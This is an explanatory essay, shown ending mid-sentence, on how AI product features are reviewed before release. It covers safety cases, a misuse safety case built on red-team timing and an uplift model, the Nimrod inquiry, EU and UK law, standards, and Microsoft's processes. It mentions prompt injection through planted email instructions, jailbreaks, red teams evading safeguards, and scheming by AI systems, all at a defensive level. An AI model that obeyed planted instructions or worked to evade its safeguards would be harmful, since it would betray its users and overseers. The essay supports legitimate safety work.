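Writing the argument down also exposes a gap in it. Suppose the first two sub-claims are true and the trial shows that users catch 90% of mistakes. If one draft in 10,000 has the wrong private file attached, one message in 100,000 will still leak something, which is ten times the limit. The case needs another sub-claim, about how often the model produces a bad draft. A team that had only collected test reports might have had plenty of evidence about the sending tool and never noticed that this number was missing.

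A fact that would undo part of the argument is called a defeater. Hawkins describes two ways to challenge a claim. One is to show that it is false, for example with a test in which a message went out before anyone approved it. The other is to show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true. For example, if everyone in the email team's trial knew that some drafts contained errors, they were probably more careful than ordinary users, so the 90% is weak evidence of how ordinary users would perform.

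In Hawkins's method, the developers write down challenges to their own argument at every level before they develop it further. For the pump, they ask whether the factory follows the design document, whether patients follow the guide, and whether the list of hazards is complete. The list omits allergic reactions, which earlier pumps had caused. The developers can answer a challenge by refuting it, changing the design or the argument, giving reasons to trust a document, setting requirements for the people who operate the product, or monitoring for problems after release.

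The email assistant's assumption has an obvious defeater. If the assistant can also create calendar invitations, it can put private information in one, and the calendar will email that information to the guests. The simplest fix is to change the design so that the calendar tool requires the same approval.

### From reactors to language models

Safety cases came out of industrial disasters. Hawkins traces them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Regulators had previously prescribed precautions. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report by Graydon and Holloway (2016), a British government committee in the 1970s criticised that approach for encouraging people to comply without thinking, and for producing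 rules so slowly that many were out of date by the time they applied. Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their own precautions. The practice spread to offshore oil, railways and defence. Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that the main standards for railway signalling and car electronics now require a safety case.

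In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed using safety cases to justify the safety of advanced AI systems, and Buhl and colleagues argued later that year for including them in company and government policy. Buhl and colleagues also sketched a safety case based on an "inability argument", which holds that the model is safe because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe even if it tries. Their sample objective is that the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

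Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted safety cases without enough of the discipline that should go with them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds "significant limitations" in the safety cases that alignment researchers have sketched, and draws on methods from established safety-critical industries.

An inability argument doesn't work for the email assistant, because the assistant can send email. The company has to argue instead that something prevents this capability from causing harm, which is much harder to measure than whether the capability exists.

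### A worked case against misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) attempt such an argument from beginning to end in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer and its AI assistant are hypothetical, and the assistant could give dangerous help if it had no safeguards. The paper is a worked proposal and reports no tests of a real product. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisations behind the paper, summarises it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* and calls it a concrete pathway but not the only one.

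The top claim is that the assistant does not increase the expected amount of large-scale harm by more than a threshold, T. The paper gives no value for T, but the developer could express it in deaths per year or money per year. Many companies describe their risk levels in words such as "high", so the developer first has to turn a word into a number.

Next, the developer narrows the problem. Experts conclude from tests of the model that it could seriously increase the risk only by helping novices carry out one kind of attack. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

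Experts write a set of harmful requests representative of what a novice would need at each stage of an attempt. The people who build the safeguards do not see the set, so that they can't tune the safeguards to those requests.

A red team then tries to get the requests fulfilled despite the safeguards, while the developer records how long each person spends. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got through and how long it took. Unlike a pass or fail result, the curve shows whether safeguards hold for an hour or a month.

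Banning accounts is one of the safeguards, but it would interrupt the test. The testers therefore keep their accounts, and the developer adds time to a tester's record whenever the system would have banned them. A separate exercise measures how long a ban delays someone. The testers earn bonuses for success, own no shares in the company, and have at least the resources a novice would have.

**The uplift model.** Hours of effort are still not a measure of harm. The developer needs to know how many people would give up, and how much harm the rest could have done without the assistant. The paper calculates risk as

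R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time people are prepared to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral is just the chance that an average attempt succeeds. The developer works out R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, and this is the number to compare with T. (In the paper, the equation for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which seems to be a misprint.)

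Here is an example with invented numbers. Experts expect 10 attempts a year and $50 million of damage from each success.

| | Chance that an average attempt succeeds | Risk per year | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | $5 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | $25 million | $20 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.4% | $7 million | $2 million |

If T is $3 million, the developer may release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them.

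The 1.4% comes from the red team's results. The model assumes that safeguards slow novices down without changing what they ask for. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can make use of 3 a day, so the unprotected assistant would take 20 days. If the red team's curve shows that evading the safeguards for 60 requests takes another 30 days, the novice reaches the same point on day 50. Anyone who would have given up after a month never gets there. As a formula,

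p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number per day and *E(r)* is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for that many requests.

A release exposes the safeguards to far more people than any red team includes, and someone may publish a way round them. The developer therefore commits not to release the assistant if the estimated risk is above T, to keep testing for as long as the assistant is available, and to correct the problem within one month if the estimate is rising toward T. In an extreme case, the correction means restricting access.

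The paper calls the month arbitrary but tests whether it is short enough. In a simulation with example settings, all the safeguards suddenly stop working while some novices are partway through their attempts. Because each attempt still takes a long time, the risk climbs gradually and crosses T after three months, so a developer that acts within one month would be in time.

**The complete argument.** The safety case puts these pieces together under three claims:

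1. The assistant can add seriously to this kind of risk only by helping novices along the one route.
2. As long as the safeguards and policies are in place, that help will not push the risk above T.
3. The safeguards will stay in place.

Supporting the second claim takes most of the work. It depends on the test requests being representative, the testers being more skilled at the task than novices, the test safeguards being no stronger than the real ones, and the model behaving in the test as it will after release.

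The main strength of this argument is that a critic can say exactly which step is wrong. Several steps are open to criticism because expert judgement is the only evidence for the model's assumptions, for most of its inputs, and for the claim that the requests are representative. Experts could easily be wrong by a factor of two about something as rare as these attempts. In the invented example, if there are 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the uplift doubles to $4 million and the assistant should not be released.

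The simulation also assumes that publishing a way around the safeguards would not attract more attempts, which seems optimistic. The evidence that the developer will act within a month is its own policy of doing so. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and some false assumptions. A developer can choose cautious values, but they warn that overly cautious ones will make the tests raise false alarms.

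### What an ordinary feature can use

A product team could, with little effort, apply several parts of the paper to the misuse case in which a scammer poses as a trusted firm. It could keep its test requests from the engineers who build the filters, reward testers for getting past those filters, and record how long they take instead of only counting refusals.

It also helps to compare what scammers can do with and without the feature. They already have templates and other AI tools. If the assistant saves a scammer ten minutes a day, a stricter filter would prevent very little fraud and might block honest people writing to their bank. If the assistant also handles the replies from hundreds of victims, it may save weeks, and the team should concentrate on that use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of uplift should be a core safety metric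 and that researchers should measure it with human users. The email team could run a modest version of such a test by giving volunteers a harmless stand-in for the scammer's task, letting half of them use the assistant and comparing the results.

The one-month response would be too slow to stop this scammer. The developer in the paper has time to react because a novice needs weeks to do harm, but a scam can succeed in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. The email team would need automatic controls, such as the cap on messages to new recipients.

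Few product teams could fill in the whole uplift model. Most don't have a panel of experts to estimate how long scammers are willing to work, and a free email feature can hardly ask every user for proof of identity. But fraud, unlike the catastrophes in the paper, is common enough to count. After a limited release, the company can measure fraud reports per million messages, and this rough count may be more reliable than a sophisticated model.

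The safety case needs separate branches for other harms. A stranger who plants instructions in an email has no account for the company to ban. When the assistant attaches the wrong file by accident, nobody is trying to cause harm, so there is no effort to measure.

Most recent work on AI safety cases concerns models, including the DeepMind case reviewed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) comes closer to a product, with a trial safety case for a coding agent in a scenario about a company called RobotCorp. The case separates harm the agent could do through the code of the company's product from harm it could do in other ways, and it records defeaters next to the claims they threaten. The case is unfinished, and the only branch developed in full depth is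 about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it.

RobotCorp's managers have to decide whether to fund more work, not whether to deploy the agent. The case is therefore only an argument that somebody could later make a case for the agent's safety, once the specified controls exist and the evidence meets its objectives. This is probably the most practical version for a feature team because it needs no working software. The email team could write its claims from a design document, leave the evidence blank, and use the blanks to decide which tests to plan.

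### When the argument is only paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's makers had finished a safety case for it the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes what went wrong. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the manufacturer. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base took no part in it, and few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the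 aircraft. According to the passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

An AI company could make the same mistakes in a week. A team whose email assistant has run for a year without a scandal will be inclined to think it is safe anyway. The team may also write the safety case without asking the support staff, who, like ground crew, see the problems first-hand because they read the complaints.

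Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, raised a more general objection in papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* includes her description of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

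Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* notes that this drew particular attention. This claim is weaker than the point about bias, since drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without a safety case.

Even defenders of safety cases take the bias seriously. Hobbs writes that, according to earlier research, it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without it. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reject some objections, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after development is over, but they find the objection about bias credible. They add that nobody has established whether most safety activities, not just safety cases, work and are worth the cost. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical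 evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an engineer who had worked on a railway safety case wrote that confirmation bias is a natural human failing and affects every kind of regulation. The engineer said the safety case had helped the team keep track of what it had and hadn't dealt with during a three-year project with 50 people coming and going.

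One remedy is to have people outside the development team review the argument. Hawkins wants this because they may know of failures elsewhere and can spot assumptions that nobody has written down. But hiring a reviewer is not enough, since the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the passage quoted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* page. For the email assistant, it would help if the reviewer tried the product as well as reading the document, and if the release had to wait until the team had answered each objection in writing.

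Explicit defeaters deal with the bias more directly, because they make looking for reasons the argument could be wrong part of the team's job. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of every challenge, including those the team has answered, so that a later reader can judge the answers. The method won't reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of. It also depends on the team choosing challenges that could defeat the argument, and a team in a hurry may prefer easy ones.

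The third remedy is to keep the case up to date after release. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls for a "living argument" that always describes the system correctly, whereas Haddon-Cave found safety cases left unused on shelves. A team can decide in advance which events will reopen the case. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements to a model and needs replacing once the model improves beyond that. For the email assistant, the triggers could be a new model version, a new tool, or a leak that the argument had ruled out. Hawkins suggests restricting or even stopping the product while the team works out what the new information means.

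Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The Nimrod Review recommended writing them in-house, keeping them short, and giving front-line staff a major role. It also recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system is safe. The new name would also suit the email assistant's safety case, which would be more useful if it opened with "These are the ways it could leak your files, and this is what we have done about each" than with "the assistant is safe".

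### Putting a number on confidence

The person approving a release may not have time to weigh a forty-page argument and wants to know how confident to be in its conclusion. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate that confidence. Typically, the analyst rates how much confidence each piece of evidence deserves, and a formula combines the ratings into a figure for the top claim.

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques, looking for cases in which each gives an absurd answer. They tried to stay close to the inventors' own examples so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the techniques. They found absurd answers for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example wasn't suited to the test.

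In one case, the argument was that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated the hazards on a list. The inventors of the technique had assumed 85% confidence that the list was complete, and calculated about 89% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised the confidence in the list to 99.9%, the result rose to 90%. When they lowered the confidence in the list to 0.1%, meaning the list was almost certainly missing something, the result was still 86%, though nobody who distrusted the list that much would be so sure that the system was safe.

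Another technique gave different results depending on how the engineers counted hazards. The evidence was very poor for one hazard but good for the others. With 21 hazards on the list, the safety claim scored 0.77 out of 1 and the argument passed. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, the score fell to 0.08 and the argument failed, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed. A third technique would assign very high confidence to a hazard list written by two engineers known to be incompetent, because they worked independently, attended the training, and left ample information about their competence.

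Graydon and Holloway don't dispute the probability theory behind these techniques, but they object that nobody has shown the results are trustworthy enough for deciding whether a critical system goes into service. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with high scores go on to have fewer accidents.

They wrote before anyone had proposed the uplift model, which estimates harm rather than confidence in an argument, but their method of trying extreme inputs still works on it. If evading the safeguards takes no time, the formula gives the protected assistant the same risk as the unprotected one, which is correct. However, the model has no input for doubt about whether the test requests are representative, so the estimate in the invented example would still be $2 million a year even if the experts lost all confidence in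 the requests.

An overall confidence figure, such as 90% confidence that an email assistant is safe, should come with a list of the claims it depends on and the evidence for each. Knowing that the weakest evidence is a trial whose volunteers were expecting mistakes would help the approver more than the figure would, because the approver could then ask for a better trial.

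## What laws and standards require before release

The email team chose to produce its hazard tables, misuse cases and safety case, and a company in a hurry could skip them. But some laws require a written assessment before certain launches. The main European requirements are in Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA; section 9 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*; Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act.

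| | DSA, Article 34 | Online Safety Act, section 9 | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Services of any size with links to the UK where users share content (section 26 covers search) | The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | Makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk |
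| Trigger | A new function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks | A significant change to design or operation | A use of personal data likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | Putting the system on the market or into service |
| Record | The assessment and its supporting documents | A written record of each assessment | The planned use, why it is necessary, the risks and the safeguards | The risk management process and test results |
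| Who sees it | The European Commission and a national regulator; later the public, with redactions | The regulator Ofcom, on request; the public gets a summary from the largest services | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains or if it asks | National authorities, on request; an outside assessor for some systems |
| Power to stop a launch | No approval needed, but the Commission can order a suspension | No approval needed, but a court can restrict the service | The authority can ban the use of the data | The maker may not sell a system that fails the requirements |

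### Which features the laws cover

Most of these laws don't apply to the email assistant, even though it can leak medical files and help scammers. The DSA's assessment duty covers services that spread users' content to the public, and email is private. The Online Safety Act exempts email. Drafting letters isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exams and policing.

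The GDPR very probably requires a data protection impact assessment for the assistant, because the assistant applies a new technology to a great deal of personal correspondence. But the duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If an employer buys the assistant for its staff, that organisation is usually the employer, which knows much less about the assistant than the company that built it.

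A data protection assessment should catch the leaked medical file but could easily miss the scammer. The scammer's victims lose money because they believe a lie, not because of how the assistant handles their data.

Other features fall under several laws. An image editor inside a very large social network comes under the DSA, the Online Safety Act and, since it handles photographs of people, the GDPR. Much of this law might not apply to the same editor in a separate app. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, said the Online Safety Act limited its power to investigate illegal images created by standalone chatbots.

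An existing service must finish its assessment before making a significant change, but a new service has three months after launch, according to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*. A start-up could therefore launch a picture-sharing app with an AI editor in January and assess it in March, while an established rival would have to finish its assessment before adding the same editor.

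### Who decides that an assessment is due

The triggers are loosely worded. The DSA gives no measure of a "critical impact", and the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* notes that the law's categories of systemic risk, such as negative effects on public health or elections, leave plenty of room for interpretation. The platform makes the first judgement, and if it decides that a new function isn't critical, it sends no report. The regulator may then not learn of the function until its public release.

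In April 2024, TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that rewarded users of its TikTok Lite app for tasks such as watching videos. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, suspected that the programme could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment. According to the EEAS's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it two days later and eventually agreed to withdraw it permanently from the EU.

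So the DSA can end a launch quickly, but in this case people were already using the product. A platform that does write a report must send it to the European Commission without undue delay, but needs no reply before it launches. (The Commission is now investigating whether X, the social network, sent one before it added functions of the chatbot Grok, as *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains.)

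The GDPR comes closer to a real release gate. If a company's data protection impact assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give advice, or up to 14 for a complex case, and it can ban the processing. But the company writes the assessment itself, and it doesn't have to consult the authority if it concludes that its safeguards are good enough.

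These laws mostly rely on penalties after the fact. A fine under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026). Under the Online Safety Act, the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

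### The AI Act and thresholds set beforehand

Article 9 of the AI Act is the closest these laws come to requiring a full safety review. The maker of a high-risk system must identify and estimate the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The maker must keep doing this after release, using what it learns from the system in operation.

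The analysis has to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means any use outside the system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense doesn't require intent to harm. Suppose a company sells a feature that ranks job applications to help recruiters decide which to read first. A busy recruiter who reads the top ten and rejects everyone else is misusing it, and the company should anticipate this.

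The maker must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has already defined. For the ranking feature, the metric could be how often qualified applicants are ranked in the bottom half of the list. The threshold could be a difference in this rate of at most two percentage points between men and women, with 95% confidence.

The Act lets the company choose the number for its threshold. A company that wrote down ten points at the start would also have defined its threshold beforehand. The Act requires thresholds to be appropriate to the system's purpose, so an authority could object to ten points, but Article 9 gives no figure to support the objection.

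As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 9. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that other EU laws already regulate. The delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards and guidelines before the requirements applied, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

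The same amendment added new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They include a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discusses. The makers of an image editor must apply this limit to its behaviour, and no risk assessment can justify an exception.

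### Voluntary standards

Companies that want more guidance than the laws give can use voluntary standards. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and some companies, including Microsoft, organise their procedures around them.

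The Govern function covers policies and responsibilities, such as naming the person who can put the email assistant's release on hold. In Map, the team describes the setting and the possible harms, including the misuse cases and hazard tables. In Measure, the team tests for those harms, for example by counting how often the assistant obeys planted instructions. In Manage, the team acts on the results, by locking the sending tool or deciding not to release the assistant. NIST asks organisations to document how much risk they will tolerate but states that it doesn't prescribe the amount, so two companies could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same assistant.

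ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard devoted to impact assessment, advises organisations on when to assess an AI system, who should do the work and who should approve the result. The written assessment should describe the intended uses, foreseeable misuse, the data and the model, and the benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society. This should lead the email team to consider both the user and the stranger whose details are in a leaked file. The standard also recommends setting thresholds for sensitive uses so that they are reviewed more closely. It is guidance, but a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, contains requirements that an auditor can check, including a requirement to assess impacts.

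Medical device makers have followed a stricter routine for decades. Their risk management standard, ISO 14971, requires a manufacturer to write its criteria for acceptable risk into a plan before it evaluates any risks. The manufacturer then identifies hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, estimates each risk, and compares it with the criteria.

A health chat that its maker intends for assessing symptoms would generally be a medical device. The plan might allow the chat to miss an emergency in at most one conversation in 100,000. If the estimated rate is one in 20,000, the maker has to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the ways to do it. A safer design comes first, such as having the chat ask about recent long flights before it answers a question about calf pain. Protective measures come next, such as an automatic referral to a nurse. Warnings and training come last, because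 people ignore them. If the risk is still too high and the maker can't practicably reduce it further, the maker must either show that the medical benefits outweigh the risk or change the device or its intended use.

ISO 14971 sets the order of work and requires the plan to include criteria for risks whose probability nobody can estimate, which is the normal situation with a new AI feature. It, too, leaves the manufacturer to choose a figure such as one in 100,000. In the EU, an outside body must certify most medical devices above the lowest risk class before they go on sale, and its reviewers can ask the manufacturer why it chose that figure. The maker of an email assistant doesn't have to answer that question unless it volunteers to.

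### How good the assessments are

None of these texts can show whether companies do the work well. The best evidence comes from regulators who have read the results, though most of those results concerned social networks and online shops, not AI features in particular.

In 2025, Ofcom collected 104 risk assessment records under the Online Safety Act. Its report, *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025), found "notable issues" with how companies had carried out the assessments. According to *New Year New Risk Assessment*, by the law firm Katten, almost all the companies met their procedural duties and many of the records were good, but 69 of the 104 named no person responsible for the assessment. Few companies made thorough use of the known risk factors to work out how their own design choices raised the risk, and the records contained surprisingly little evidence that safeguards worked. Most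 important for review before a launch, many records gave no sign of how the company would assess new features.

The ratings look optimistic. No platform rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm or depression, and one major platform claimed to be low-risk for every harm it analysed, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025). The foundation is a suicide prevention charity that campaigns for tougher enforcement, but its figures come from Ofcom's analysis. A platform could honestly believe that its safeguards had reduced the risk, but that belief doesn't support a low rating without evidence that the safeguards work.

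The foundation accuses Ofcom of tacitly endorsing these ratings by challenging so few of them. But *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) reports that Ofcom told 11 platforms it had serious concerns, and all 11 sent revised assessments or more information. Snapchat revised its assessment only after Ofcom reviewed the first version. The new version was materially better, and Ofcom says the company must now put a broad range of safety measures in place as a result.

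The European Commission has gone further and fined companies for poor assessments. In May 2026, it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Testers working for the Commission bought products from Temu, as the company could have done itself, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems, according to NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million*.

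An AI team could easily repeat Temu's mistake by copying a standard list of AI risks into its assessment without testing its own feature. It could also repeat the mistakes for which the Commission fined AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million in July. *EU fines Chinese company AliExpress €550m over sale of illegal goods* (Vimal, 2026) reports that AliExpress had overstated how well its systems detected and removed illegal products, and had not properly checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings. DW reports that AliExpress plans to appeal.

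An assessment can also leave out an important feature. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual DSA reports assessed Grok as a risk, even though X had built the chatbot into its service. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and asks how effective self-assessment can be if platforms choose what to include.

Platforms' risk reports show some signs of progress. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that most platforms treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025, while this year's reports consider generative AI across all kinds of harm. Google, for instance, added the risk that users form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Progress on risks to elections and public debate looks slower. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil-society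 groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change between the first two rounds of reports, which still blamed these risks mainly on bad actors.

Better reports would not necessarily make users safer. At a hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026) in November, the chair cited an Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the Online Safety Act's child-safety duties took effect. Companies had already written their children's risk assessments by then. But nine months is a short time, and exposure depends on much more than the quality of an assessment.

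## What Microsoft, Google and Meta say they do

The laws let companies design most of the review themselves, so the scrutiny a feature gets depends largely on which company builds it. At Microsoft, the email assistant's team would start by filling out a long form about the people the assistant could affect. At Google, the team would have to test the assistant against company policies and put it through expert review. At Meta, an AI system would probably give the team its first answer.

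Most of what outsiders know about these procedures comes from the companies, which show their best work. Meta is a partial exception because journalists obtained some of its internal documents.

### Microsoft's form

Microsoft (2022) has published the form its product teams fill in, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*. The team describes in plain language what it is building, gives the planned release dates and lists the intended uses. For each use, the team names the people affected and explains how the system could help or harm each of them. The table for this has ten blank rows, which encourages the team to think beyond the user and the customer.

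Some questions have a fixed set of answers. For example, the team describes the role of humans by picking one of five options, which range from people dealing with problems only after the system raises an alert to the system doing nothing until a person approves. The email assistant's first design, which sends without asking, would be close to the first option, and the version with a locked sending tool would be the last, so a reviewer could tell the two designs apart from this answer alone.

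The question about misuse is open-ended. The team has to define misuse, "whether intentional or unintentional", explain how it could hurt each group of people, and consider whether marginalised groups would suffer differently. Unlike a misuse case, the form has no separate spaces for the misuser, the functions they need and what their plan depends on. A careful team will work these out anyway, but a hurried one could write only "scammers might abuse the assistant".

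The team must get the required approvals before it begins development. At a minimum, the product manager checks that the form is complete. On the form, the reviewer confirms that people with different expertise worked on the document together, but not that the feature is safe. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

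### When a feature misses its target

The form belongs to a larger set of internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard. In the 2022 version, Microsoft tells teams to set "Responsible Release Criteria", such as an acceptable error rate, and to plan how they will test for them. Teams also have to record how long it would take to switch the feature off everywhere. (The Standard recommends FMEA for predicting failures.)

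Missing a target doesn't automatically stop the release. For several of the Standard's goals, the team consults the reviewers named on its form and writes a plan for managing the shortfall until it can meet the target. If the target concerns reliability and safety, the team must also reconsider the intended uses and update the documentation. Suppose the email assistant follows one planted instruction in 400 when the limit is one in 1,000. The team could stop offering unsupervised replies, keep the drafting function, and test again.

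Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard allows a target to change after the results are in. For some high-impact uses, a central team called the Office of Responsible AI reviews the failed results and decides what to do. Under the Standard, the team must document any changes to the criteria, which makes it harder to change a target quietly.

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, with contributions from more than 80 employees. The new version has core requirements for every model, platform and application, and extra ones for particular cases, such as agents. One extra set, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers products that hold open-ended conversations and remember the user. Teams must use techniques to prevent the product from behaving like a person, and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

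The new Standard also has a chapter for AI applications that Microsoft buys from other companies and deploys for its staff or customers. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the rules now depend partly on whether the company develops a component or deploys it. For a bought application, the team must document the residual risk and its reasons for going ahead despite that risk.

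### Which features get a closer look

With nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in the year, or about ten every working day, Microsoft's experts couldn't examine them all in equal depth. About 30% of the cases involved agents.

Microsoft employees begin by answering a small set of factual questions, and software uses their answers to send them the requirements for their product's level of risk. Facts are a better basis for this than opinions because a team that likes its product may honestly believe it is low-risk, but would have to lie to deny that an email assistant can send email. Microsoft says it has also added quality checks on how products are sorted.

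The features that could do the most damage get a separate Sensitive Use review. A team must request one if foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of the following:

- **A serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities.** One example is a system that decides who gets priority for health care.
- **Significant physical or psychological injury.** An example is a system that gives safety alerts in a factory.
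- **A restriction of human rights.** An example is computer vision in public places that could discourage people from assembling.

The scammer who uses the email assistant is a borderline case. People could lose their savings, but financial loss isn't itself a criterion, so the team would have to argue that the fraud causes psychological injury or affects the victims' opportunities. Microsoft seems to apply the criteria broadly in practice. It says Copilot Cowork qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities, which aren't part of any of the three criteria.

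Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, roughly a quarter of all the cases it has received since 2019. More than 30% concerned agents or other autonomous features. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for health care and life sciences.

The Office of Responsible AI works with the product teams on these cases. A council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sits above the office and holds quarterly oversight meetings. It is less clear who can refuse a release. Microsoft says the Sensitive Use programme provides "oversight" and "guidance", and either word could mean the power to block a release or only informal advice.

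### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is the real product most similar to the email assistant. It sends messages, schedules meetings and edits documents for office workers. According to Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, a public description of the product, it runs on models from Anthropic. Microsoft didn't train those models, so its own safety work has to focus on what surrounds them.

The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified the main risks as prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable work. The developers then built tests for these risks. Some checked whether an attacker could make Cowork email the wrong person, act without approval or exceed its permissions. Others checked whether Cowork used the right recipients and content when nobody was attacking it. The email team's hazard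 analysis would lead to much the same tests.
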